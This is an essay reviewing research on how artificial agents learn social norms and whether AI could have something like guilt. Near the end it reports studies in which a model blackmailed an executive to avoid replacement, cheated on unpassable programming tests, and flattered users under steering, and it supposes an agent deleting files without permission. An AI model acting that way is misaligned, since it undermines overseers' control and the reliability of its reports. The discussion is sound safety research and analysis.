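Evolutionary models leave open how a mind handles norms. But programmers who want an artificial agent to learn a community's norms must specify what it notices, what it already knows about rules, how it learns and what makes it comply. If the agent succeeds, those components are enough for the task, at least in its simple world. Researchers are aiming for normative competence, the ability to work out from behaviour and sanctions which norms a community enforces, and to act on those norms.

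### Agents that punish together

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, trained groups of agents by reinforcement learning in a simulated world. An agent can punish another by zapping it with a beam. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, the program records disapproval if it zaps and approval if it doesn't. All the agents receive these records, as if through gossip.

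Each agent has a classifier that learns from the records to predict whether the group would approve of another agent's recent behaviour. It also has a built-in motive to punish whatever the group disapproves of. Agents change colour according to what they have recently done, so an agent can detect an offence it didn't witness.

If a few early zaps happen to hit agents that behaved in a particular way, the classifiers learn the pattern and more agents start zapping that behaviour. The behaviour is then no longer worthwhile, so agents give it up. In two games where selfishness leaves everyone worse off, groups of these agents free rode less and earned more reward. The norm that emerged depended partly on chance, and another norm would sometimes have been better for the group.

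These agents have a built-in motive to punish, but they learn to comply because being zapped as punishment is unpleasant. Norms can therefore emerge and last without any intrinsic motive to follow them, as long as others punish reliably. But such an agent would have little reason to follow a rule when nobody could zap it for breaking the rule, such as waiting at an imaginary traffic light.

The programmers also told the agents which events counted as disapproval, whereas people often have to work this out. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a car horn, which can be a reprimand or a warning.

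Raphael Köster and colleagues (2022) gave their agents a ready-made classifier instead of one that learned. They found that adding an arbitrary rule, which researchers call a "silly rule", could help agents learn to comply with norms and enforce them. Human societies have many silly rules, such as rules about what to wear on one's head. Later experimenters have used them because an agent can't already know them.

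### Inferring a rule from restraint

Agents can also learn norms without seeing anyone punished. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) gave agents a list of 68 possible rules and had them assume that everyone shares whichever ones are in force. The agents eat apples and live beside a river that needs regular cleaning. If an agent passes up an apple it could easily have eaten, an observer has some evidence of a rule against eating it.

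In the model, agents usually choose the more valuable action. The probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. Suppose eating a nearby apple is worth 2 and walking on to another is worth 1. Without a rule, an agent would walk on about 27% of the time. If a rule lowered the value of eating the apple by 3, the agent would walk on about 88% of the time. Each time an observer sees an agent walk on, it multiplies its odds in favour of the rule by 0.88/0.27, or about 3.3. An observer that started by giving the rule a 5% chance would give it 65% after three such observations and 95% after five.

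In the main experiment, a newcomer joined three experienced agents who followed five rules, such as one requiring cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30% polluted. The newcomer learned most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas earlier agents that learned from rewards had needed millions. It tended to conclude that there was no rule requiring farmers to pay cleaners in apples, because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed.

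The newcomer also inferred too many rules. By the end it had accepted 83% of the real ones, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. Some of the others overlapped with real rules, while the rest described mere regularities. For example, regular cleaning kept the river from becoming more than 55% polluted, so nobody moved when it was that dirty, and the newcomer concluded that moving then was forbidden.

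When older agents died and novices replaced them, a rule against eating too many apples survived even if each agent lived for only 50 steps. Duties that applied only to certain roles faded even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because novices had few agents to learn them from. In another experiment, three novices with no existing norms to learn still converged on shared rules, many of them silly. Each novice tried out rules that might exist, which gave the others evidence for those rules.

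These agents can quickly learn which rules are in force through general-purpose inference, even without sanctions. But they start with the concept of a rule, a list of candidate rules and a built-in disincentive to break any rule they accept. Oldenburg and Tan deliberately left motivation aside, since programmers can often build the motivation to comply into machines. Their work therefore adds little to the debate about where people get the concept of a rule or the motive to follow one.

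### Normative modules for language models

Large language models are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Their training text describes more norms than any person could read about, so testing whether they can learn a new norm is more informative than testing whether they know existing ones.

In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) gave a GPT-4 agent a separate component for norms. The agent, instructed to "be a good citizen", joined a farming village where chieftains announced which fruit everyone should pick. The other villagers were programmed either to all follow the same chieftain or to ignore the village's only chieftain, and to criticise anyone who did otherwise.

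Before the newcomer acted, its normative module used GPT-4 to predict whether the villagers and each chieftain would criticise the action. It then gave more weight to chieftains whose views matched the villagers' reactions. For example, if each mismatch halved a chieftain's weight, four mismatches would leave her with a sixteenth of it.

When five villagers ignored the only chieftain, a newcomer with the module almost completely stopped picking her fruit, while one without it often kept picking it. When several chieftains competed, the newcomer with the module picked the right chieftain's fruit at least 90% of the time, while the one without it frequently failed to settle on that fruit. Sarkar and colleagues ran each condition only three times, and the newcomer had to learn only whose announcements counted, not what the rule was.

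The module sent its questions to a general-purpose language model. GPT-4 could apparently predict criticism when asked, but didn't reliably do so unprompted. A normative module like this does a specialised job with general-purpose parts, so it is closer to Heyes's cognitive gadget than to an inherited norm system, although programmers, rather than culture, install it.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) set a harder problem, in which nobody announced the norm. A small language model joined two others in debating difficult multiple-choice questions. The other two followed a norm such as including a smiley face, writing exactly three paragraphs or replacing "a" with the made-up word "velmish". If the newcomer's message complied, they shared their reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. Otherwise they replied "No response." Over 50 questions, the newcomer gradually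 watched less and took part more.

With only a memory of its last ten debates, the newcomer rarely complied with the norms, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. A version that used Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, also largely failed to follow them. Wynn and colleagues then tried four normative modules, each of which rewrote the newcomer's message before the residents saw it.

| Module | How it works |
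|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Makes the message resemble past conversations, without stating a rule |
| Infer + Edit | States a rule that would explain past conversations, then applies it |
| Theory of Mind | Keeps notes on what each agent seems to believe about the norm, and revises its own guess |
| Contrastive | Compares the residents' messages with those that met a refusal, and looks for the difference |

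The modules generally helped, but unevenly. Direct Edit had the highest average compliance, about 61%. Infer + Edit reached 63% with the strongest model, Gemma 4 31B, but only 12% and 6% with two others, probably because a model that infers the wrong rule then applies it.

Some failures had little to do with norms. With the same model and module, the newcomer began its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when the norm required it, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time when the norm required that word instead. The two rules are equally simple, so the difference must come from quirks in how the model learns or produces text.

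Wynn and colleagues conclude that language models need an explicit structure for learning norms, but their comparison doesn't quite establish this. The newcomer with only a memory was told to restart the conversation if others wouldn't engage, but its instructions didn't mention a norm. In three of the four modules, the language model was told that the residents had a hidden rule or criterion. These modules may therefore have helped partly by hinting that there was something to find, which a person new to a village has to realise without being told.

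### Copying more than the norm

Wynn and colleagues next gave individual residents habits that nobody enforced. In one debate the norm was to include a lightning symbol. The Theory of Mind module found this rule, but its description also required a star and the words "side" and "velmish", which were only habits. The better a newcomer followed the norm, the more habits it tended to copy. Modules that took refusals into account copied fewer habits but still copied some.

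Copying everything can be sensible when it has no drawback. A newcomer can't tell from a refusal what was missing, but if it includes both the lightning and the star, it will be admitted regardless of which one matters. Wynn and colleagues therefore added a drawback by limiting messages to 200 words and giving residents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet.

Children copy useless actions less when the actions do damage. A newcomer that could do the same should have dropped the sonnet and kept following the norm. Instead, accuracy and compliance fell steeply with nearly every module and model, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B. They fell most where copying had been most common, so Wynn and colleagues infer that the copying continued.

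The evidence is weakest for Direct Edit, because it was told to make the message consistent with the patterns in past conversations and so had no reason to leave the habits out. The Contrastive module is a fairer test, because it was told to find the smallest rule that explained the refusals. It also had trouble separating norms from habits.

### Fifty hidden norms

A month later, *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on a wider range of norms. A newcomer enters a simulated café where other customers are running their own errands. Everyone is subject to one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as leaving by the left door, moving only on even-numbered turns, queuing in a zigzag or sitting in the area reserved for their shirt colour. Customers can break the norm, but a red cross appears on those who do. At least one customer doesn't know the norm, so the newcomer has violations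 to observe.

After 200 steps, the newcomer uses its written description of the norm in new tests, half of them in a different building, such as a library or a bank. Li and colleagues designed the tests so that the shortest route would always break the norm. The newcomer achieves "joint success" if it completes its errand without ever breaking the norm. The table gives the percentage of café tests that ended in joint success.

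| Newcomer | Where agents may go | How or when they may move | How they queue | How they share space | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| Better of two reinforcement learners | 44.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
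| Best human result for each of 25 norms | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about twice as often when Li and colleagues told it the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the norm rather than applying it. What the best model, Claude Opus 5, learned also carried over to other places: it still succeeded in 51.3% of tests in unfamiliar buildings.

Fifty people tried two norms each, and Li and colleagues kept the best result for each of the 25 norms, so the human score of 88% reflects the best of about four people on each norm rather than an average. This shows that people can solve the tasks, but a typical person might score well below 88%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since these tests, so the best current models may do better.

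The reinforcement learners had no language and trained separately on each norm for a million steps. The better one learned some places to avoid in the café, but its joint success fell to 2% in other buildings. The other always finished its errands when violations and collisions had no penalty, but completed only about a tenth of its goals when they were penalized. It may have learned that doing very little was safest.

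The language models learned mainly from their own mistakes. Their descriptions of the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw others break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents broke this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but the model revised its belief only after it received a penalty itself. Human participants, by contrast, reported relying mainly on watching others or on both observation and their own experience.

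The way the models received the evidence may explain part of this pattern. Their memory recorded in words whether they had been sanctioned, while another agent's violation appeared for a single step as a red cross in a picture. Even so, 173 counterexamples should have been easy to detect. Oldenburg and Tan's learner could find rules from compliance alone, so the NormGym models failed to use evidence that a general-purpose method can use.

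Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Before training, it never achieved joint success. Training it to choose permitted actions raised its joint success rate to 2.0%, and training it to judge other agents' actions didn't raise the rate. Training it to do both raised the rate to 13.7%, or seven of the 51 tests, but the model still hardly revised its beliefs after observing others.

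### Do the models only imitate?

Wynn and colleagues conclude that language models imitate behaviour without working out whether it is a norm. Li and colleagues think imitation doesn't generally explain their models' successes. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 100% and gave all the other customers an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every step or leaving by the same door. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and it still scored 100% on six of the eight. It did worse on the other two, which were about forbidden doors. In one, it took the pauses as evidence of a rule about queueing and giving way.

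The two findings conflict less than they seem. Wynn and colleagues mostly used smaller models and counted every habit that a newcomer copied. Li and colleagues counted errands completed without a violation, so a newcomer that copied the pauses could still succeed more slowly. Copying the others' choice of door would have caused failure, but in those tests the newcomer had explicit instructions about which door to use. Li and colleagues also tested only norms that the model had already mastered, so it was less likely to make mistakes.

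Their test was harder in one respect, though, because all the other customers shared the habit, which made it look more like a norm than one resident's fondness for stars did. GPT-5.6 Sol still did not treat the habit as a norm, which is some evidence that a strong model can use sanctions to tell norms from habits.

Other results from NormGym support Wynn and colleagues. In Claude Opus 5's final descriptions, 43% of the rules had no basis in either the norm or the instructions. In one case, the model correctly described how to queue but added an exit route and several areas to avoid. Researchers could help settle the question by testing the same model in NormGym and counting the habits it copies when only one customer has them and when all customers do.

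### Norms from pattern completion

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) explain human norms without a dedicated norm module. They propose that the brain contains something like a language model trained on the surrounding culture, and that people act by completing patterns. In effect, a person asks what someone like her does in a situation like this, and then does it.

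Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana. She will most likely eat the apple. If she remembers that eating apples is forbidden, she will probably eat the banana. A request from her friend Bob to save him the apple would work the same way, but she would remember the prohibition in many more situations.

Reinforcement models treat a frown as a punishment. For Leibo and colleagues, it is mainly information that makes some continuations less likely, so bystanders can learn from it too. If a woman tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the friend learns something about what people expect of prime ministers, even if the prime minister doesn't hear the comment. A rule a person has just learned is held in memory, where she can state it and argue about it. With enough repetition, it becomes part of the network, where it works automatically and is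 hard to put into words.

This theory could explain why people wait at an imaginary traffic light without proposing a special motive to comply. They would wait because that is what people like them do at red lights. The theory has more trouble explaining why doing the right thing so often takes effort, if people simply do what they predict they will do. Leibo and colleagues could answer that when a person is tempted, two strongly predicted actions compete.

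They consider their theory simpler than those that specify in advance what people value. But much of the complexity is in the trained network, and they say little about how a child would acquire such a network. They stay neutral about nature and nurture, so even if they are right, some of what makes the network possible could be inherited and specialised.

Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers will adopt a population's norms by observing sanctions. Language models are the kind of network they have in mind, but in the two studies from late 2026 the models often failed to do this. A defender of the conjecture could reply that those models had only a short memory of recent events, whereas people have time to absorb norms through repetition.

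The copying fits the theory better, because a system that continues the patterns around it will tend to continue harmless habits as well as norms. Adults' tendency to confuse what is common with what is right also fits. Children's selective copying is harder to explain, unless children have also learned when to ignore a pattern.

The theory is closer to the modular approach than it appears. Leibo and colleagues think people learn to guide their decisions with sequences of questions, such as "What kind of situation is this?" A normative module for a language model also consists largely of questions and instructions. Supporters of both approaches could therefore agree that people think about norms in specialised ways, but disagree about whether children learn or inherit them.

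### What machines can show about human minds

If a machine can learn norms without some component, that component isn't strictly necessary. Vinitsky and colleagues built agents that followed norms without an intrinsic motive to comply, and Oldenburg and Tan built agents that learned rules without sanctions. Neither result shows that people learn or follow norms the same way.

Failures by artificial agents are harder to interpret than successes. Language models know a great deal about existing norms but have trouble picking up new ones from what others do, which suggests that reading about norms is poor preparation for learning them from experience. People have also had years of practice at joining groups and being corrected, so the models' difficulty doesn't show that people inherited a special mechanism. The small model trained in NormGym received only 200 updates, far less practice than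 a person gets in childhood.

Researchers can remove a single component from a machine and leave everything else intact, which is a clear advantage over studying patients with brain injuries. Sarkar and colleagues in effect did this when they compared newcomers with and without a normative module. But the module also gives the language model extra questions to consider, which might help it with many kinds of problem. To show that the benefit is specific to norms, researchers would need to give the model the same amount of help with a matched task that involves no norm.

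All the successful systems began with the concept of a norm. Vinitsky and colleagues labelled disapproval for their agents, Oldenburg and Tan supplied a list of rules, and language models are trained on text in which the concept appears very often. The reinforcement learners in NormGym came closest to starting without it, and the best of them learned little more than which places to avoid.

A more direct test would be to train a general-purpose learner on recordings of what one child saw and heard up to the age of three, and then show it someone playing a game wrongly, as in the experiments with puppets. If it distinguished a mistake from an unusual but permitted move, and expected the rule to apply to everyone, the child's experience would contain enough information to learn both without a mechanism specialised for norms. That would strongly support Heyes's side of the poverty-wealth test.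 If it failed, a better general-purpose learner might still succeed on the same recordings.

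## Whether artificial agents could have something like guilt

Suppose an AI agent tidying a company's shared folder has been told to ask before deleting anything, but it deletes a colleague's files without asking. To respond with something like guilt, it would have to detect that it had broken a rule and attribute the loss to itself rather than to the colleague or a faulty disk. It would then have to enter a state that lasted for a while and made it do worse by its own measure of success. That state would have to lead it to repair the damage, perhaps by restoring the files and telling the colleague, and to ask first next time.

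Ordinary software already does some of this. A backup program restores files no matter who deleted them, and an error log is a lasting record that does the program no harm. A machine's response would resemble guilt only if it made repairs and changed its behavior because it had detected its own violation of a norm.

Something like guilt would not require an artificial agent to feel anything. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that resembles an emotional person's and comes from a model's internal representations of emotion concepts. The paper leaves open whether any experience accompanies this behaviour.

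### Guilt by design

In 2009 Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam described an "ethical adaptor" for armed military robots. After an attack, the program compared the damage to civilians and buildings with the robot's forecast. If the damage was worse, the program added to a running total called guilt. As the total passed a series of thresholds, the robot lost the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. The total couldn't fall during a mission, and only a human review could reset it.

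This state lasts and changes what the robot does next. But because the robot doesn't repair anything or learn what it did wrong, the state is more like penalty points on a driver's license than remorse.

Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that subtracts guilt from its reward, using the guilt-aversion formula from economics. They tested it in the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone.

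| | Agent's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 40 | 40 |
| Agent hunts stag, partner hunts hare | 0 | 30 |
| Agent hunts hare, partner hunts stag | 30 | 0 |
| Both hunt hare | 20 | 20 |

A selfish agent that expects its partner to hunt hare should also hunt hare. The guilt-averse agent also estimates what its partner will do and what its partner expects it to do. It uses these estimates to work out how much the partner expects to earn. If the partner then earns less, the agent loses the shortfall multiplied by its sensitivity to guilt, which was 200 in this version.

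Suppose the agent estimates that its partner expects 25. If both hunt hare, the partner gets 20, so the agent's reward is 20 − 200 × 5 = −980. If the agent hunts stag alone, its reward is 0, because it catches nothing but the partner gets 30, which leaves no guilt to subtract. The agent therefore does better by hunting stag whatever its partner does. Any guilt sensitivity above 4 would have the same effect here.

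After 500 steps, pairs of these agents cooperated more than pairs of guilt-averse agents that never updated their estimates of what a partner thought they would do. The difference was largest when both agents started out unlikely to cooperate. But the mechanism depends on high expectations, because an agent that thinks its partner expects a payoff of 20 or less incurs no guilt penalty when both hunt hare.

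The formula also ignores who is at fault when the partner gets less than expected. Suppose the agent thinks its partner is 50% likely to hunt stag and is certain that the agent will hunt stag. The partner's expected reward is then 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 30 = 35. If the agent hunts stag and the partner goes after a hare, the partner gets 30, and the agent loses 1,000 to guilt even though the partner's own choice caused the shortfall. A person might be annoyed by this, but would hardly feel guilty. The agent also doesn't make amends. It only becomes less likely to repeat actions that earned it a low reward.

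A design that Cimpeanu and colleagues describe comes closer to the full list. Each time an agent does something it classes as wrong, a counter goes up by 1. When the counter reaches the agent's threshold, the agent can lower it by apologising or punishing itself, either of which leaves it worse off. It can also change its behaviour. The programmer still decides what counts as wrong, and the agents in the simulations only punish themselves, so the victim gets nothing.

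### The "guilty" vector in a language model

Nobody designed guilt into large language models, but they learn from text that describes many guilty people. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for traces of this learning in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025.

They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 per emotion. The instructions forbade naming the emotion, so a guilty character might wipe his palms or avoid his landlord's calls. The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded its internal activity, which at each point in a text is a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists over all the stories about one emotion, leaving out the opening of each story, and subtracted the average for all the emotions:

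guilty vector = average activity for guilty stories − average activity for all emotions

Finally, they removed the main patterns of activity found in emotionless conversations. The resulting vector is a direction in the space of possible activity. Researchers can measure how far the model's activity points in that direction, or "steer" the model by adding the vector while it writes.

One of the stories about guilt describes a man who pawned the ring his grandmother had given him. In another, a manager skips a safety inspection, a contractor nearly dies, and the manager falsifies the paperwork. The vector therefore mixes broken rules, harm and betrayed trust, and can't show which of them matters most. It also isn't specific to guilt, since it makes the word "shame" more likely as well as "conscience" and "blamed".

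The vector became active when a user wrote that she had forgotten her mother's birthday and been caught at a party instead. It was also active while the model wrote a monologue for a fictional AI that had started to pursue its own survival, most strongly where the character admitted to scheming. In both cases the guilt belonged to someone other than the model. The model uses the same representations for itself, its users and invented characters.

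Steering with the guilty vector affects what the model writes. When the model completed "He feels" with the vector added, it described a man who was ashamed and thought himself unforgivable. When it completed "I feel", it wrote in the sample answer that it felt attentive and ready to help, but was somewhat unsure whether it had feelings at all.

In a further experiment, the researchers made vectors from dialogues instead of stories and steered the model as it replied to "Hi, Claude." When steered toward guilt, the model produced a garbled confession about having disclosed information on its training, ending "I should have told you earlier", although nothing had happened for it to confess. In the list of requirements, a violation leads to guilt, which leads to confession, but here the model made up the violation after the experimenters had induced the guilt.

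Among the dialogue vectors, the one for "the other speaker is angry" was most similar to those for feeling sorry, guilty and docile, and steering with it made the model apologise. Its similarity to "guilty" was only 0.34, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Apologising because someone is angry, whether or not one has done anything wrong, looks more like appeasement than guilt.

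Training the model to act as an assistant barely changed the average activation of the "guilty" vector, which fell by 0.002 across a set of test prompts. By comparison, "brooding" rose by 0.040 and "spiteful" fell by 0.030. But the prompts that Sofroniew and colleagues discuss are about matters such as flattery, loneliness and the model's retirement, which give the model little reason for guilt.

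### Does the guilt last?

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, calls the model's emotion vectors "local" because they represent whatever emotion matters to the text the model is reading or about to write. They don't by themselves keep track of the assistant's own state. In this they differ from human guilt, which can last all morning, even while the person is doing something else.

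Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a more lasting signal. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character's emotion was sometimes hidden or irrelevant to the conversation. It identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue; chance was about 7%. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

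A language model can still look back at earlier text. If the conversation shows that it deleted the files, it can reread that record and produce a guilty response each time the subject comes up. That might be enough for repair later in the same conversation. But these responses aren't a continuing burden, and they end with the conversation unless the model has some other form of memory.

The vectors might also create a penalty through the model's preferences. The model tended to prefer activities that activated vectors for pleasant emotions, and steering it with the "hostile" vector while it read about an activity lowered that activity's score by 303 points, on the kind of scale used to rank chess players. If the "guilty" vector has a similar effect, the model would be less inclined to choose an act it associated with guilt, as in guilt aversion. But this penalty would apply before the act,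 not after it.

The study's most striking results are about other emotions, so they aren't evidence about what guilt does. In a test scenario, an early version of the model could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. It did so 22% of the time without steering, and 72% of the time when steered slightly with the "desperate" vector. Steering with "desperate" also made it cheat more on programming tests that it couldn't pass honestly, while steering with "loving", "happy" or "calm" made it more likely to flatter users.

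In one of the cheating examples, the model describes a violation without any sign of guilt. With "calm" suppressed, it considered whether it was "supposed to CHEAT", wrote a program that checked only part of the data, and produced a celebratory response when the tests passed. Naming the cheating didn't lead it to confess or fix the program. This is a single transcript from a model under artificial pressure, so it doesn't show how the model usually behaves.

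| Requirement | Ethical adaptor | Guilt-averse learner | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects its own violation | Only as damage worse than forecast | Only as a partner's disappointment | Sometimes says so in its reasoning |
| Attributes it to itself | Takes this for granted | No | Can say so, but the vector also responds to other people's guilt |
| Lasting state with a cost | Yes | A cost, but no lasting state | No clear evidence |
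| Repairs the harm | No | No | Can write an apology or confession |
| Behaves differently later | Yes, until the review | Yes | No evidence that guilt causes this |

Researchers could look for the missing links by adapting the experiment in which three-year-olds seemed to knock over a block tower. In some trials the model would delete a file against instructions, and in others another agent would. After an unrelated task, the model could restore the file by giving up part of the budget for its own work. If it made more effort to repair its own damage than the other agent's, and suppressing the guilty vector removed that difference, the model would have something much closer to guilt than an apology is.

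### Knowing about guilt

A system can know a lot about guilt without having any. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested such knowledge by asking 871 Americans and six language models how people would react to 450 everyday norm violations, such as taking credit for a co-worker's work.

| Who answered | How often they expected the violator to feel shame | How often they expected guilt |
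|---|---|---|
| People | About 19% | About 22% |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | 13–17% | 19–27% |
| Three smaller open models | 24–28% | 28–32% |

The larger models' average ratings were fairly close to people's. But in all the models, guilt was more strongly correlated with shame than it was in people, and shame was less strongly correlated with embarrassment. Rai and colleagues calculated the human correlations from individual people's ratings, but used one set of ratings per scenario for each model. Disagreement between people could therefore have weakened the human correlations, though that wouldn't explain why the correlation between shame and embarrassment was stronger in people.

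The models also underestimated a kind of guilt that people can feel without having done anything wrong themselves. When people predicted the emotions of a violator's family and close friends, shame and guilt made up about 19% of them, compared with 4–11% in the models' predictions. The models predicted almost none for acquaintances and strangers, and mostly predicted that onlookers would condemn the violator. A model advising a family after a son's theft might therefore fail to account for his mother's wish to make amends for him.

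All these answers are predictions about people. A psychopathic offender can tell moral violations from conventional ones without feeling remorse, and a model that predicted guilt perfectly could likewise feel none about its own mistakes.

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether emotions affect what models do. It compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 participants simulated by four language models that are now old. Each participant saw one player divide 30 points with another, and could give up some of their own 10 points to cancel the divider's earnings. Some had to rate how pleasant and intense their feelings were before deciding.

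Rating their feelings made both people and models punish more, and the effect was larger in three of the models than in people. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions may come from an intermediate emotional state. A simpler explanation is that a model that has just written a strongly negative rating will tend to continue with text that is consistent with it. Liu and colleagues compared rating feelings with solving a maths problem on the same kind of grid, but only in people.

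Even on that interpretation, the emotion is closer to anger than to guilt, because the models were reacting to another player's unfairness. To study guilt, researchers would have to let the models divide the points unfairly themselves, then test whether rating their feelings made them more willing to compensate the other player.

### Whether to build it in

Cimpeanu and colleagues think ethical machines may need the capacity to evaluate their own actions and repent. They describe guilt as a kind of "self-debugging", in which an agent detects that it has broken a norm, works out what it could have done instead and corrects itself. The agent that deleted the files would benefit from this, but programs can analyse their errors without guilt. Guilt could add a penalty that stops the agent from putting off repairs whenever it has something more rewarding to do.

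Cimpeanu and colleagues also argue that showing guilt can restore trust and repair a relationship, because it signals that a person accepts the group's judgement. They acknowledge that people can also display guilt strategically, to avoid punishment. This is a bigger problem for language models, which can produce a moving apology in seconds. In Rosenstock and O'Connor's models of human apology, guilt was more likely to evolve when it was hard to fake.

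Anthropic warns against taking a model's emotional language at face value. In the programming tests, steering with the "desperate" vector increased cheating even when the model's written reasoning stayed calm. Anthropic suggests monitoring emotion vectors directly, which could make faking harder. But a monitor for remorse would have to distinguish the model's own guilt from a user's or a fictional character's, which the "guilty" vector doesn't do. Training models to show more remorse might teach them only to display it. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly worry that penalising negative emotions could teach models to conceal them.

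A better signal would be a sacrifice that others can check. An agent that had deleted files could give up its permission to delete anything until a person reviewed the case, much as Arkin's robot lost its weapons. Its colleagues could then rely on the restriction without judging whether the agent was sincere.

Guilt can also make an agent easy to exploit. In simulations by Cimpeanu and colleagues, guiltless defectors exploited agents that reformed whether or not their partners felt guilt, though such agents could survive where they mostly dealt with one another. The agent that Nguyen and colleagues built can be exploited too, since it doesn't consider whether its partner is guilt-averse. If its partner always hunts hare, it may keep hunting stag and earn nothing. A selfish partner in the Stag Hunt has a reason to switch to stag, because that would raise its own reward from 30 to 40, but in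 a prisoner's dilemma it would have no such reason to cooperate. An assistant that felt guilty whenever a user was upset could likewise be manipulated into concessions by anyone who pretended to be hurt.

The most serious objection applies if the machine feels the guilt. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so, because conscious machines might suffer. Cimpeanu and colleagues describe human guilt as working through suffering, so a programmer who gave a conscious machine that kind of guilt would be making it suffer on purpose, possibly in thousands of copies at once.

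Subtracting 1,000 from a simple learner's reward is very unlikely to cause suffering. That is less certain for a large model trained to brood over its mistakes, and Sofroniew and colleagues' results don't show whether such a model could feel anything. This uncertainty is a reason to try logs, lost permissions and compulsory repairs first, since they can serve many of guilt's functions without an agent designed to feel bad.
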